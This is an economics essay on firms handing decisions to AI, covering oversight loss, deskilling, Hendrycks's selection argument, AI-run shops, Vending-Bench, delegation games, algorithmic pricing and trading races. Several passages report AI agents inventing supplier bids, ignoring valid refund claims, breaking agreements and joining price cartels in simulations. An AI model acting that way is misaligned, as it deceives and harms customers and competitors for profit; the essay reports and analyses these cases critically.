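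A real monopoly is an imperfect test, because competition can also discourage firms from giving up control. The first clinic to stop having doctors read its scans could lose patients to a more careful rival, a risk a monopoly doesn't face. Still, Australia's welfare agency has no competitors, and it gave up control anyway. Under Robodebt, a scheme the government began in the mid-2010s to save money, the agency let software calculate debts from averaged yearly incomes and removed most of the human checking. The government later dropped the debts, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The software was far simpler than modern AI, but the case shows that an organisation can abandon oversight it badly needs without a rival pushing it to.

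### When less checking is no loss

Firms may also be right to give up some checks, because a reviewer can overturn correct decisions as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a careful loan officer corrects 60% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she fixes 6 errors per hundred cases and introduces 1.8. If it is wrong in 1%, she fixes 0.6 and introduces nearly 2, so the bank would make fewer errors without her.

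*An Economy of AI Agents* uses the same two probabilities to determine who should decide last. It should be whoever has the higher ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of introducing one. The loan officer's ratio is 30, so she should decide after an AI that corrects half of all mistakes and spoils 5% of correct decisions, which has a ratio of 10. An AI that corrected 90% and spoiled 1% would have a ratio of 90 and should decide after her. For now, people should probably decide last, but better AI could reverse the order or leave people out altogether.

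An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gives some evidence on this. Participants put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgement. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

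If this carries over to firms, part of the drop in human checking is a gain, and g is positive for those decisions. But fact-checking is a favourable case, because researchers can establish which answers are right. If an AI confidently and wrongly refuses a whole category of borrowers, the error may go unnoticed for years, and the AI's confidence is then a poor guide to which cases people should review.

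### Losing the skill to check

Paying a checker well is no use if she can no longer tell a good loan from a bad one. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which concerns how to keep people able to take over when AI fails, includes a result from Singh and colleagues that its title for the section calls the "reliability paradox". In the model, people learn when they deal with a case the AI gets wrong, and they forget when they leave cases to the AI. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting, skill holds steady only if people work at least this share of the cases themselves:

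h = γ/(φπ + γ)

If φ is ten times γ, people must handle half the cases when the AI fails in 10% of them, 91% when it fails in 1%, and 99% when it fails in 0.1%. The paper's estimate for radiology is more than nine scans in ten. A hospital that followed this rule would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

These shares depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. If they learn even a tenth as much from that as from working out a failure, the share needed at a 1% failure rate drops from 91% to 48%, and it never exceeds half. The share still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn as much from correct answers as from failures.

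A hospital with no rivals faces the same costs and benefits, so competition explains little of this loss of skill. Competition matters mainly if a hospital would have paid to preserve the skill but can't charge more than hospitals that let it lapse.

Hila suggests how people can lose control of decisions without anyone deciding that they should. Users who care most about output come to trust fluent answers, check less and so discover errors late. This requires no rivals. Other users add a second pressure, which inside a firm comes from colleagues: once most people have stopped verifying carefully, those who still do fall behind. A monopoly that promotes whoever clears the most files can have this problem too, but it can change how it promotes people. Over time, people become less able to judge the results, and undetected errors accumulate. Hila assumes the payoffs that produce this dilemma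 and doesn't measure them.

The monopolist test gives a different result for skills that workers take with them when they change jobs. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where junior staff learn by doing entry-level tasks and later become managers. Lawyers, for instance, review contracts for years before they advise clients. When a firm automates those tasks, its juniors learn less. But their skills are useful throughout the industry, and each firm is too small to affect the supply, so it ignores the loss. A single firm that employed everyone in the industry would take that loss into account and automate less.

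Here the number of firms does matter, but the firms harm each other through the pool of people they hire from, whether or not they compete for customers. This harm fits the spillover e better than the share shift m, and would continue even if every firm were equally fast.

The model can also settle in either of two states. In one, firms automate a little and juniors learn a lot. In the other, firms automate much or all of the entry-level work and learning slows or stops, which the paper calls a human-capital trap. Cheaper AI improves the first state, because it helps managers create new tasks for juniors to learn from, but worsens the second. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose experiment Afrouzi and colleagues cite, found that people randomly assigned to use AI learned fewer skills. This supports the basic mechanism but not the existence of a trap.

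Firms' profits are about the same in both states, so workers bear nearly all of the loss. If that is right, an industry could lose most of the people able to oversee its AI, and its firms would have little reason to want the old arrangement back. In the model, however, skill matters only for what it adds to production. The model leaves out the mistakes an experienced manager would have caught, and if those are expensive, firms may regret losing those people.

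## Whether firms that delegate first pull ahead

The examples of the two hotels, Critch's boards and the bank with instant rivals all depend on the share shift, the business that slower firms lose to faster ones. The examples so far used invented figures for it, so we need to know what firms that moved first have actually gained.

### Growth without anyone's consent

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks made the boldest case for a large shift. He argued that evolution can occur among nonliving things if they differ, they keep or pass on their traits, and some traits do better than others. Companies meet these conditions because they differ in how much they leave to AI, most keep their habits from year to year, and some grow faster than others. If those that leave more to AI grow faster, they will come to dominate the economy even if most owners would have preferred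 to keep people in charge.

Economists have argued along these lines since Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer can predict which road will still have traffic the next day without knowing the drivers' plans. In the same way, he thought, an economist can predict what surviving firms will be like without assuming that their managers are clever or even want profit.

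Selection can also work inside firms. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to split a change in average performance into two parts. One part comes from some firms growing faster than others, and the other comes from sorting within each firm, as when a retailer copies its most profitable AI agent to ten more shops and drops the rest. The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, whatever the causes of the change, so it can't alone show how large either part is.

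For the part between firms, simple arithmetic gives a sense of the speed. Suppose delegating firms start with 5% of a market, so that they have €1 of sales for every €19 that the others have. If they grow 10% a year faster, that ratio rises by a tenth each year, and they reach half the market when it has grown 19-fold:

years = ln 19 / ln 1.10 ≈ 31

| Delegating firms grow faster by | Years from 5% to half the market | Years from 5% to nine-tenths |
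|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 149 | 260 |
| 10% a year | 31 | 54 |
| 25% a year | 13 | 23 |
| 50% a year | 7 | 13 |

Delegating firms gain share slowly at first because there are so few of them. With a 10% advantage, their share rises from 5% to only about 5.5% in a year. The other firms can lose share without losing any customers, for example if the delegating firms grow by 10% a year while the others stay the same size.

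A hotel owner who likes having a human manager in charge could keep one for the rest of her working life if delegating rivals grow 10% a year faster, but probably not if they grow 50% faster. In the first case she will see what the faster hotels are doing long before they crowd her out, and may copy them, but that choice would depend on what she values and what she expects her rivals to do. The claim that her preferences don't matter holds only when the advantage is very large.

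Firms with thin margins are an exception. A supermarket that makes €2 of profit on every €100 of sales would lose €1 on the same goods if it had to match a 3% price cut by automated rivals. It could then survive only as long as its savings lasted, not 31 years. Hendrycks could also reply that AI improves every few months, so a 10% advantage may not stay at 10%. Both points are reasonable, but they hold only if AI gives firms a real advantage.

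### What rivalry did to firms before AI

The best evidence on Red Queen races among firms is older than today's AI. Barnett and Hansen's research on Illinois banks, mentioned at the start, looked at which banks failed. Illinois restricted branches for most of the twentieth century, so a bank's rivals were mainly the other banks in its own town. A simplified version of their model is

failure rate = baseline × exp(−αE + βR)

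where E is how much competition the bank has been through and R is how much its rivals have. A bank with more experience of competition is less likely to fail, and one whose rivals have more is likelier to fail. If αE and βR rise by the same amount, they cancel and the bank is as likely to fail as before, although it and its rivals have all become better at banking.

The estimates fitted this pattern only for recent experience. Competition a bank had faced long before made it more likely to fail, as Barnett and Hansen had predicted. Banks also did worse when they faced many groups of rivals that had entered the market at different times, since what works against one group may not work against another. An early lead could therefore become a handicap. The same may happen to a bank that automates its lending around today's models when those models change.

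Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues (2008), in *The Red Queen effect*, studied individual competitive moves. According to Smith School's *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, they covered all the major competitors in 11 American industries where public companies accounted for at least 70% of sales. They extracted more than 4,700 moves, such as price changes, new products and added capacity, from almost 77,000 newspaper, magazine and trade articles. They recorded only the earliest report of each move and counted the days until a rival reacted.

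A firm that made more moves performed better, but its moves also led rivals to make more moves, and faster, which then reduced the first firm's performance. The strength of the effect depended on the industry and on the firm's position in it. Two of the researchers advise managers in concentrated or slow-growing industries to be more cautious, because firms there depend more on what their rivals do, but they say acting is always better than not acting.

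That advice goes further than the evidence allows. Firms that are doing well can afford more new products and price cuts, so good performance may be partly a cause of these moves rather than a result. The articles also recorded only moves that journalists could see. Competitors notice when an airline opens a route, but they can't easily see that it has stopped having people approve its fuel purchases. The first firm to delegate such a decision may therefore keep its advantage longer than the firms in this research did. But rivals that do find out can often rent the same AI model from the same supplier within a day.

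### How one firm's AI affects the rest

Delegating firms pull ahead partly by earning more and partly by leaving other firms with less. These effects usually occur together, but Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, describes a case in which they don't. The firms in his model sell identical goods at the market price and have to hire staff before they know what demand will be, but AI lets them know in advance.

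In a hypothetical city of small bakeries that all sell the same loaf, half the days are busy and half are slow. A bakery without AI hires the same number of people every day. A bakery with AI hires more for busy days, when bread is expensive, and fewer for slow ones. Adjusting staff this way is worth more to a bakery that can easily bake more by adding people. Gans measures how easily output grows with staff using a number α between 0 and 1. At α = ½, four times the staff bake twice the bread, and at a higher α extra staff add more.

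Gans works out the case of α = ½. The other two rows below use his equations with α = ⅓ and α = ⅔. Profits are shown before subtracting the cost of the AI, and 100 is what a bakery earns when no bakery has the AI.

| | First bakery with AI | Each bakery when all have AI | Last bakery without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = ⅓ | 111 | 108 | 101 |
| α = ½ | 125 | 111 | 100 |
| α = ⅔ | 171 | 115 | 95 |

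The first adopter does very well at α = ⅔, but its advantage shrinks as others follow. When many bakeries bake more on busy days and less on slow ones, the price of bread moves less, so knowing it in advance is worth less. The last bakery without AI loses only 5, loses nothing, or even gains a little. At a low α, bakeries with forecasts cut back on slow days by more than they expand on busy ones, so they bake less on average and every bakery gets a better price.

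Gans adds another reason why holdouts may not suffer much. If bakeries with AI all start hiring on the same morning, wages go up, and a bakery without AI can guess from this that a busy day is coming. Firms have less reason to buy the forecast if they can infer it without paying.

He also concludes that when α is at least ½, all firms adopt AI if it pays for the first one, because the gain from adopting grows as others adopt. But in his own example the gain shrinks as others adopt. At α = ½ it falls from 25 for the first bakery to 11 for the last, and at α = ⅔ it falls from 71 to about 20. If the AI cost each bakery 15, adoption at α = ½ would stop at about 58% of bakeries.

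Holdouts fare worse in the long run. Good profits attract new bakeries until the profits disappear, and Gans shows that the average price of bread then falls below its pre-AI level for any value of α. A bakery without forecasts that only just broke even at the old price would lose money at the new one. In this model, the pressure to adopt comes mainly from new competitors over several years, and much less from the first neighbour to buy the software.

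The model describes AI that makes forecasts, which a baker can use while still deciding whom to hire. It also leaves out the kind of competition the hotels face, where a guest who doesn't get an answer tonight books another hotel. Still, it is a reason not to assume that rivals lose whatever a delegating firm gains.

### Shops that AI runs

Several companies have tested whether AI can run a business by itself. The best documented test is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of its Claude model, called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a record of what it had paid for stock. In this second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared,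 and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. Claudius had been answering requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, and now it had to research both first. Prices went up and customers waited longer. This fits poorly with the view that delegating firms win because they are fast, since the AI did better once it slowed down.

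Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite Cash's management. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids it. Claudius once offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

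People did more of the work in this business than its reputation suggests, including delivering goods, stacking shelves and getting the agents out of trouble with customers. Claudius had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. Buying stock, the decision that most exposed the shop to loss, was therefore never delegated in the sense used here. Sales were also small. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its seven real vending machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods in total, or about $2,000 each, before costs.

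The results were worse once the customers were outsiders. Futurism reports that an AI-run kiosk in the Wall Street Journal newsroom started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop, signing a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and giving an AI agent called Luna a $100,000 budget and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired the staff. It also forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance rules it had written, according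 to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A month later Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited an SFGATE report whose headline described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

The founders had said from the start that they didn't expect the shop to make much money, so its losses are weak evidence that AI can't run one. Rent alone is $90,000 a year, a lot for any new boutique selling candles and books. Success elsewhere is equally hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a Stockholm café two weeks after Andon Labs put an agent in charge of it. Curious customers visit the first café with an AI manager but are less likely to make a trip for the tenth, so the Stockholm café's gain from going first would disappear when rivals followed.

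### A simulated year of vending

Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models, though not between models and people. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may cheat it, and handles failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

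TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the summer, in a test where three models ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street. That is about 18% of the $63,000 estimated for a human. The comparison is rough, because nobody actually earned that amount and competition may have lowered the scores. Even so, a vending company that replaced a competent manager with one of these agents would probably fall behind, unless the manager's salary exceeded the difference in earnings.

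A small machine could easily earn too little to pay for a manager's time. A person who spends a day a week on a business that makes $63,000 a year is well paid for it, but few people would do that work for $11,000. Delegation may therefore come first in businesses this small, where no one gives up control because no person would have managed them anyway.

The scores are also rising quickly. If the two tests are comparable, the best result went up by about 40% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released less than six months apart.

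How Opus 5 won matters for Hendrycks's argument. It invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke cooperative agreements with its competitors. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, behaved much better but did worse in the test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in three other Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, if less often.

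If firms judge agents by a year's profit, they will tend to keep the ones that behave like Opus 5. This selection within the firm could happen without any manager wanting a dishonest agent. It needn't happen, though, because a real vending company that doesn't pay refunds loses customers and faces disputed card payments and fines, and a simulated year probably understates these losses. Two or three models are also too few to establish a general trade-off between good behaviour and profit.

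### Managers who overrule the software

Firms more often have to decide whether managers can overrule the software than whether to leave every decision to one or the other. If overruling the software makes decisions worse, a firm that stops managers from doing so gains an advantage over rivals that still allow it.

Long before current AI, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). The software sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, and managers could ignore it. People hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer than people hired without it. Managers who more often picked a yellow applicant when a green one was available ended up with people who left sooner, which suggests that they weren't acting on useful information the test had missed.

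In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported in Management Science on a field experiment they ran at a car parts retailer. Software recommended which parts to stock, and the retailer's merchants could override it. Overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average, but they helped with newer products whose sales were still growing and hurt with mature and declining ones. This makes sense, since software has little past data to learn from when a product is new.

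In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) similarly assumes that an AI in charge of strategy is strong where data is plentiful and weak where a decision calls for judgement. He infers that an AI needs formal authority least where it is strongest, because the people under it will see that it is usually right and go along with it. If he is right, a firm could get most of the benefit of AI advice without handing over the decision. The hiring managers in the 15 firms don't fit this very well, since many of them overruled software that was outperforming them.

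*Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person or with an AI. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more offers, and they were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. The firm benefited from the AI while people kept control of hiring, so a rival would not have to give up that control to get the same gain.

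All these results measure better decisions, which are part of the own gain g. None of the researchers observed whether the firms took business from their rivals.

### What adopters have gained so far

Lu Fang and colleagues, in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), ran randomised experiments at a large online retail platform, adding AI to seven customer-facing tasks. Sales rose by 0% to 16.3%, depending on the task. This is among the cleanest evidence that AI can bring in more sales, but it shows a one-time increase, not faster growth every year. If firms that together held 5% of a market gained 16% once from their rivals' customers and then grew at the same rate as everyone else, their share would rise to about 5.8% and stay there. To reach half the market, they would need another gain of the same size every year for about twenty years.

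Firms also often become less profitable at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run, especially at older firms, which had to rearrange their production around it. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster if they survived, but looking only at the survivors makes going first seem safer than it was.

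In Europe, Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimated that adopting AI raised firms' labour productivity by about 4%. As with the retail platform, this is a change in level rather than in growth rate. In a business with margins as thin as a supermarket's, 4% could be decisive, but a law firm could probably ignore a rival's gain of that size for years. And Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity.

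In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the newest large survey, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. However, the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on their company's earnings before interest and tax was 37%, no higher than the year before. If agents were already helping early adopters pull ahead, that share should have begun to rise. Respondents may not be counting gains that went into lower prices, and profits often take more than a year to respond. Companies can also scale up agents without delegating decisions to them. But McKinsey sells advice on AI and has no obvious reason to understate what companies gain from it.

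Some early movers have had to bring people back. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, including chats about refunds, returns and disputes. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and estimated that it would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

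Klarna retreated only partly, since it kept the assistant, and a company that can hire people back within months hasn't permanently lost control. But customer service is easy to restaff, and a bank that had let go of its experienced loan officers might find rehiring much harder. Klarna's competitors could read about its mistake and avoid making it themselves.

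## Whether firms are worse off once all have delegated

A firm that delegates first loses its lead when its rivals catch up. All of them are then worse off than before if the own gain g is smaller than the spillover e. Nobody seems to have measured both for AI across a whole industry. However, economists have studied since the 1980s how profits change when every owner in a market hands decisions to an agent. There is also evidence from petrol stations and stock exchanges, where software has made decisions for years.

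### Agents with orders to oversell

John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), studied owners who reward managers for sales as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), worked out how competing owners who care only about profit would reward their managers. The managers in both papers are human, but an owner can give software the same aim.

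Imagine two cement makers that each decide how many tonnes to produce a day. The price in euros is 100 minus the tonnes they produce together, and a tonne costs €10 to make. To earn the most, a firm should produce

(90 − the rival's tonnes)/2

If both owners decide for themselves, each produces 30 tonnes, the price is €40 and each earns €900 a day.

Now one owner delegates and tells the agent to maximise profit plus €22.50 for every tonne it sells. The agent produces more, as if cement were cheaper to make than it is. The rival faces a lower price and cuts back to 22.5 tonnes, while the agent produces 45. The price falls to €32.50, and the owner who delegated earns about €1,013 while the rival earns €506. The owner could not have achieved this by announcing 45 tonnes, because its most profitable output against a rival that produces 22.5 tonnes is about 34, so the rival would expect it to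 cut back. The agent's instructions make the 45 tonnes believable, provided the rival knows about them and the owner can't easily withdraw them.

If both owners delegate, each does best to set its agent a bonus of €18 a tonne. Each agent then produces 36 tonnes, and the price falls to €28.

| | Tonnes a day | Profit a day | Fraction of 90² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm delegates | 30 | €900 | 1/9 |
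| This firm delegates alone | 45 | €1,013 | 1/8 |
| Only the rival delegates | 22.5 | €506 | 1/16 |
| Both delegate | 36 | €648 | 2/25 |

The 90 is the gap between the highest price anyone would pay for a tonne and what a tonne costs. The fractions are the same for other prices and costs. Each firm does better by delegating whatever its rival does, yet when both delegate, each earns 28% less, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The agents save nothing and make no mistakes, so g is zero and the whole loss is spillover from the extra cement. Customers pay €28 a tonne instead of €40, which leaves them €792 a day better off by economists' usual measure, consumer surplus, while the two firms together lose €504 a day.

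Fershtman and Judd show that the bonuses shrink towards zero as the number of firms grows, but the loss can still be severe when there are only a few. In their model, each of five cement makers earns a profit of about €60 a day, compared with €225 if none had delegated.

The argument assumes that rivals know each other's instructions. Fershtman and Judd thought this reasonable because firms rarely change managers' contracts and competitors learn about them over time. A firm can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in a minute, so ordering the agent to oversell may deter rivals less than giving a manager the same order.

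The outcome also depends on how well the agent obeys. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, the manager wants to sell more than the owner would like and bargains over the bonus. If the manager's bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below one third, the cement makers are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, they are in an assurance game. At one half, a firm that delegates alone earns €759, less than the €900 it earns when neither delegates, so each owner is content to hold back if the other does. But if both have delegated, each earns €288, and an owner who took back the decision would earn only €127. Software doesn't bargain with its owner, but an agent that sells too cheaply whatever its instructions, as Claudius did in Anthropic's shop, could have a similar effect.

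### The same owners, competing on price

The result reverses when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. For example, suppose two hotels each sell 105 rooms a night, minus one for every euro they charge, plus three for every four euros their rival charges. A room costs €20 a night to service. If both managers maximise profit, each hotel charges €100, sells 80 rooms and earns €6,400 a night.

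An owner can do better by setting pricing software to treat each room as if it cost about €47. The software then charges €116. The rival can now attract guests at a higher price, so it raises its own rate to €106. If both owners use such software, each does best by setting the assumed cost at about €49 a room.

| | Room rate | Profit a night |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hotel delegates | €100 | €6,400 |
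| This hotel delegates alone | €116 | €6,576 |
| Only the rival delegates | €106 | €7,374 |
| Both delegate | €123 | €7,659 |

Delegating is again each owner's best choice whatever the rival does, but here both owners are better off when both delegate. An owner that doesn't delegate also benefits when its rival does. Guests pay €23 more for the same room.

The outcome depends on how rivals react. A cement maker produces less when a rival produces more, so each owner wants an aggressive agent that will make the rival cut output. A hotel raises its rates when a rival does, so each owner wants a gentle agent. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) also concludes that delegation moves firms that choose output towards perfect competition and firms that choose prices towards collusion.

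### Petrol stations with pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins, the gap between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as many more price changes a day. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used the decisions of brand headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

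The 2020 Assad working paper found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with two stations, average margins did not change when one adopted, but they rose by 28% when both did. Harrington (2024) quotes a passage from the published version that reports the same pattern for markets with three stations. The software seems to have weakened competition. If it had only improved predictions of how much drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too.

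If the margin was 8 cents a litre, a rise of 28% adds about €1.10 to the price of a 50-litre tank. Higher margins don't guarantee higher profits, because stations also pay for the software and may sell less fuel. But drivers can't easily use less petrol at short notice, so the stations probably earned more, which suggests they were better off once both had adopted the software, not trapped. Margins rose little until both stations had adopted it, so each had reason to hope that its rival would buy it too.

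Harrington points out that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Rivals may have been running the same program, so these results may not carry over to firms with unrelated systems.

Speed alone can also raise prices. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), compared online retailers selling the same allergy medicines. Some could change prices every hour and others only once a week, and the faster ones charged less. In their model, a slow retailer has little reason to cut its price because it knows a fast rival will respond at once. The two hotels would behave the same way if one fixed its rate for a week and the other's software responded immediately. The slow hotel would charge €116 and earn €6,576, and the fast one would charge €106 and earn €7,374. Both would earn more than the €6,400 they earned when they were equally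 slow, which suggests that holding out does not always leave a firm worse off.

Brown and MacKay's mechanism does not explain the higher margins at German petrol stations, though. It predicts higher margins when only one rival has fast software, but the German margins rose only when both had it.

### Language models that hold back

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models that chose output did not compete hard, contrary to what Vickers and his successors would expect. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price, as with the cement makers. In this experiment, each firm also decided how much to invest in lowering its costs. The models saw their own past decisions and profits, total output and the price, but not the rules of the market or what kind of rival they faced.

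Against a program that always made the Nash equilibrium choice, OpenAI's GPT-4 learned to make the same choice in all three runs, after 30 rounds on average. Against a program that chose the best response to the previous round, it also ended up close to the equilibrium price. But when GPT-4 played both sides, in nine runs of 300 rounds, the models produced much less than the equilibrium amount, sometimes only half. Average prices ranged from about 10% above the equilibrium to roughly double it, and profits were usually higher, though not always evenly shared.

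The market's design made cutting output unusually attractive. Customers spend the same total whatever the price, so if both firms cut output, they save production costs without losing revenue. In the equilibrium, each firm makes 50 units at a price of 1 and earns 20 after investment. If each makes 25, the price doubles, each earns 32.5, and customers get half as many goods.

A firm could still earn more by raising its output to about 46 while its rival stayed at 25. It would then earn 36.8 and the rival 17.9. Each round was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and by mostly keeping their output low, the models earned more than two well-informed rivals would if they played only once.

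Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. They argue that the models weren't just bad at the game, because they invested close to the best amount and because programs that always choose the best response would have returned to the equilibrium within about three rounds. The second argument shows that the equilibrium was easy to reach, but not that GPT-4 avoided it on purpose. GPT-4 is also an old model, and there were only nine runs. Still, the newer Claude models that joined price cartels in the vending simulations offer some support for the collusion interpretation.

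In the five-firm version, the result depends heavily on who takes part. When GPT-4 ran all five firms, with market shares from 5% to 35%, prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium, and the smallest firm more than doubled its profit by selling more while the large firms held back. When best-response programs replaced GPT-4 at the two largest firms, prices and profits fell almost to the equilibrium. A few owners who instruct their agents to compete harder could therefore eliminate the extra profit for every firm, including their own.

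### The race to trade first

Firms in high-speed share trading handed decisions to software long ago, and economists have measured the resulting race better than any other race to automate decisions. When a price moves on one exchange, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the first firm to trade on them makes an almost riskless profit.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same share index. A typical opportunity to profit from such a gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms became much faster, but the profit per opportunity barely changed. Budish and colleagues blamed exchanges' practice of processing orders one at a time as they arrive, which gives the whole profit to whoever is first, even by a millionth of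 a second.

In a hypothetical example, three equally fast firms share $90 million a year from such trades, and a faster connection costs $20 million a year. If none upgrades, each earns $30 million. If only one upgrades, it takes the full $90 million and earns $70 million after the cost, while the others get nothing. If all three upgrade, they split the $90 million again and earn $10 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma without any spillover, because each firm's $20 million loss equals what it spends on speed.

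*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how much is at stake in trading races, using 2.2 billion messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages include failed attempts to trade (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*), so they reveal the losers of a race as well as the winner, while ordinary market records show only completed trades. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, and the most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long, so a firm that had someone approve each trade would lose every race.

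The average race was worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. Races are so common that Aquilina and colleagues estimate their total value at about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets. For investors, the races work like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or 50p on every £10,000 traded. Market designs that ended the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

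The $5 billion is the prize before subtracting what firms spend on cables, computers and engineers, so the estimates don't show whether firms are worse off than they would be at a slower speed. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses, and they may like a race that is too expensive for newcomers. They could also want everyone to spend less on speed but still oppose a reform that ended the races, because it would remove the prize along with the expense.

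Trading firms can also lose money when they lose oversight of their software. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out large numbers of unintended orders for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $400 million. That loss was a large deduction from Knight's own gain from automation, but few firms would count such a loss when they compare themselves with a slower rival.

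### Industries where AI chooses the strategy

Prices and trades are small decisions that firms repeat constantly. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm also lets AI choose its business model, such as being the cheapest supplier or a specialist. Each firm's agent has a list of possible business models, perhaps billions. It estimates what each would earn, picks the one that looks best, and corrects its estimates from the results. But it sees results only for the business models it tries, so a wrong estimate of one it hasn't tried can last forever.

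The paper proves that such a market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Agents then forecast the results of their own choices almost perfectly and make the best choices according to those forecasts. However, they may never try some better business models on the list.

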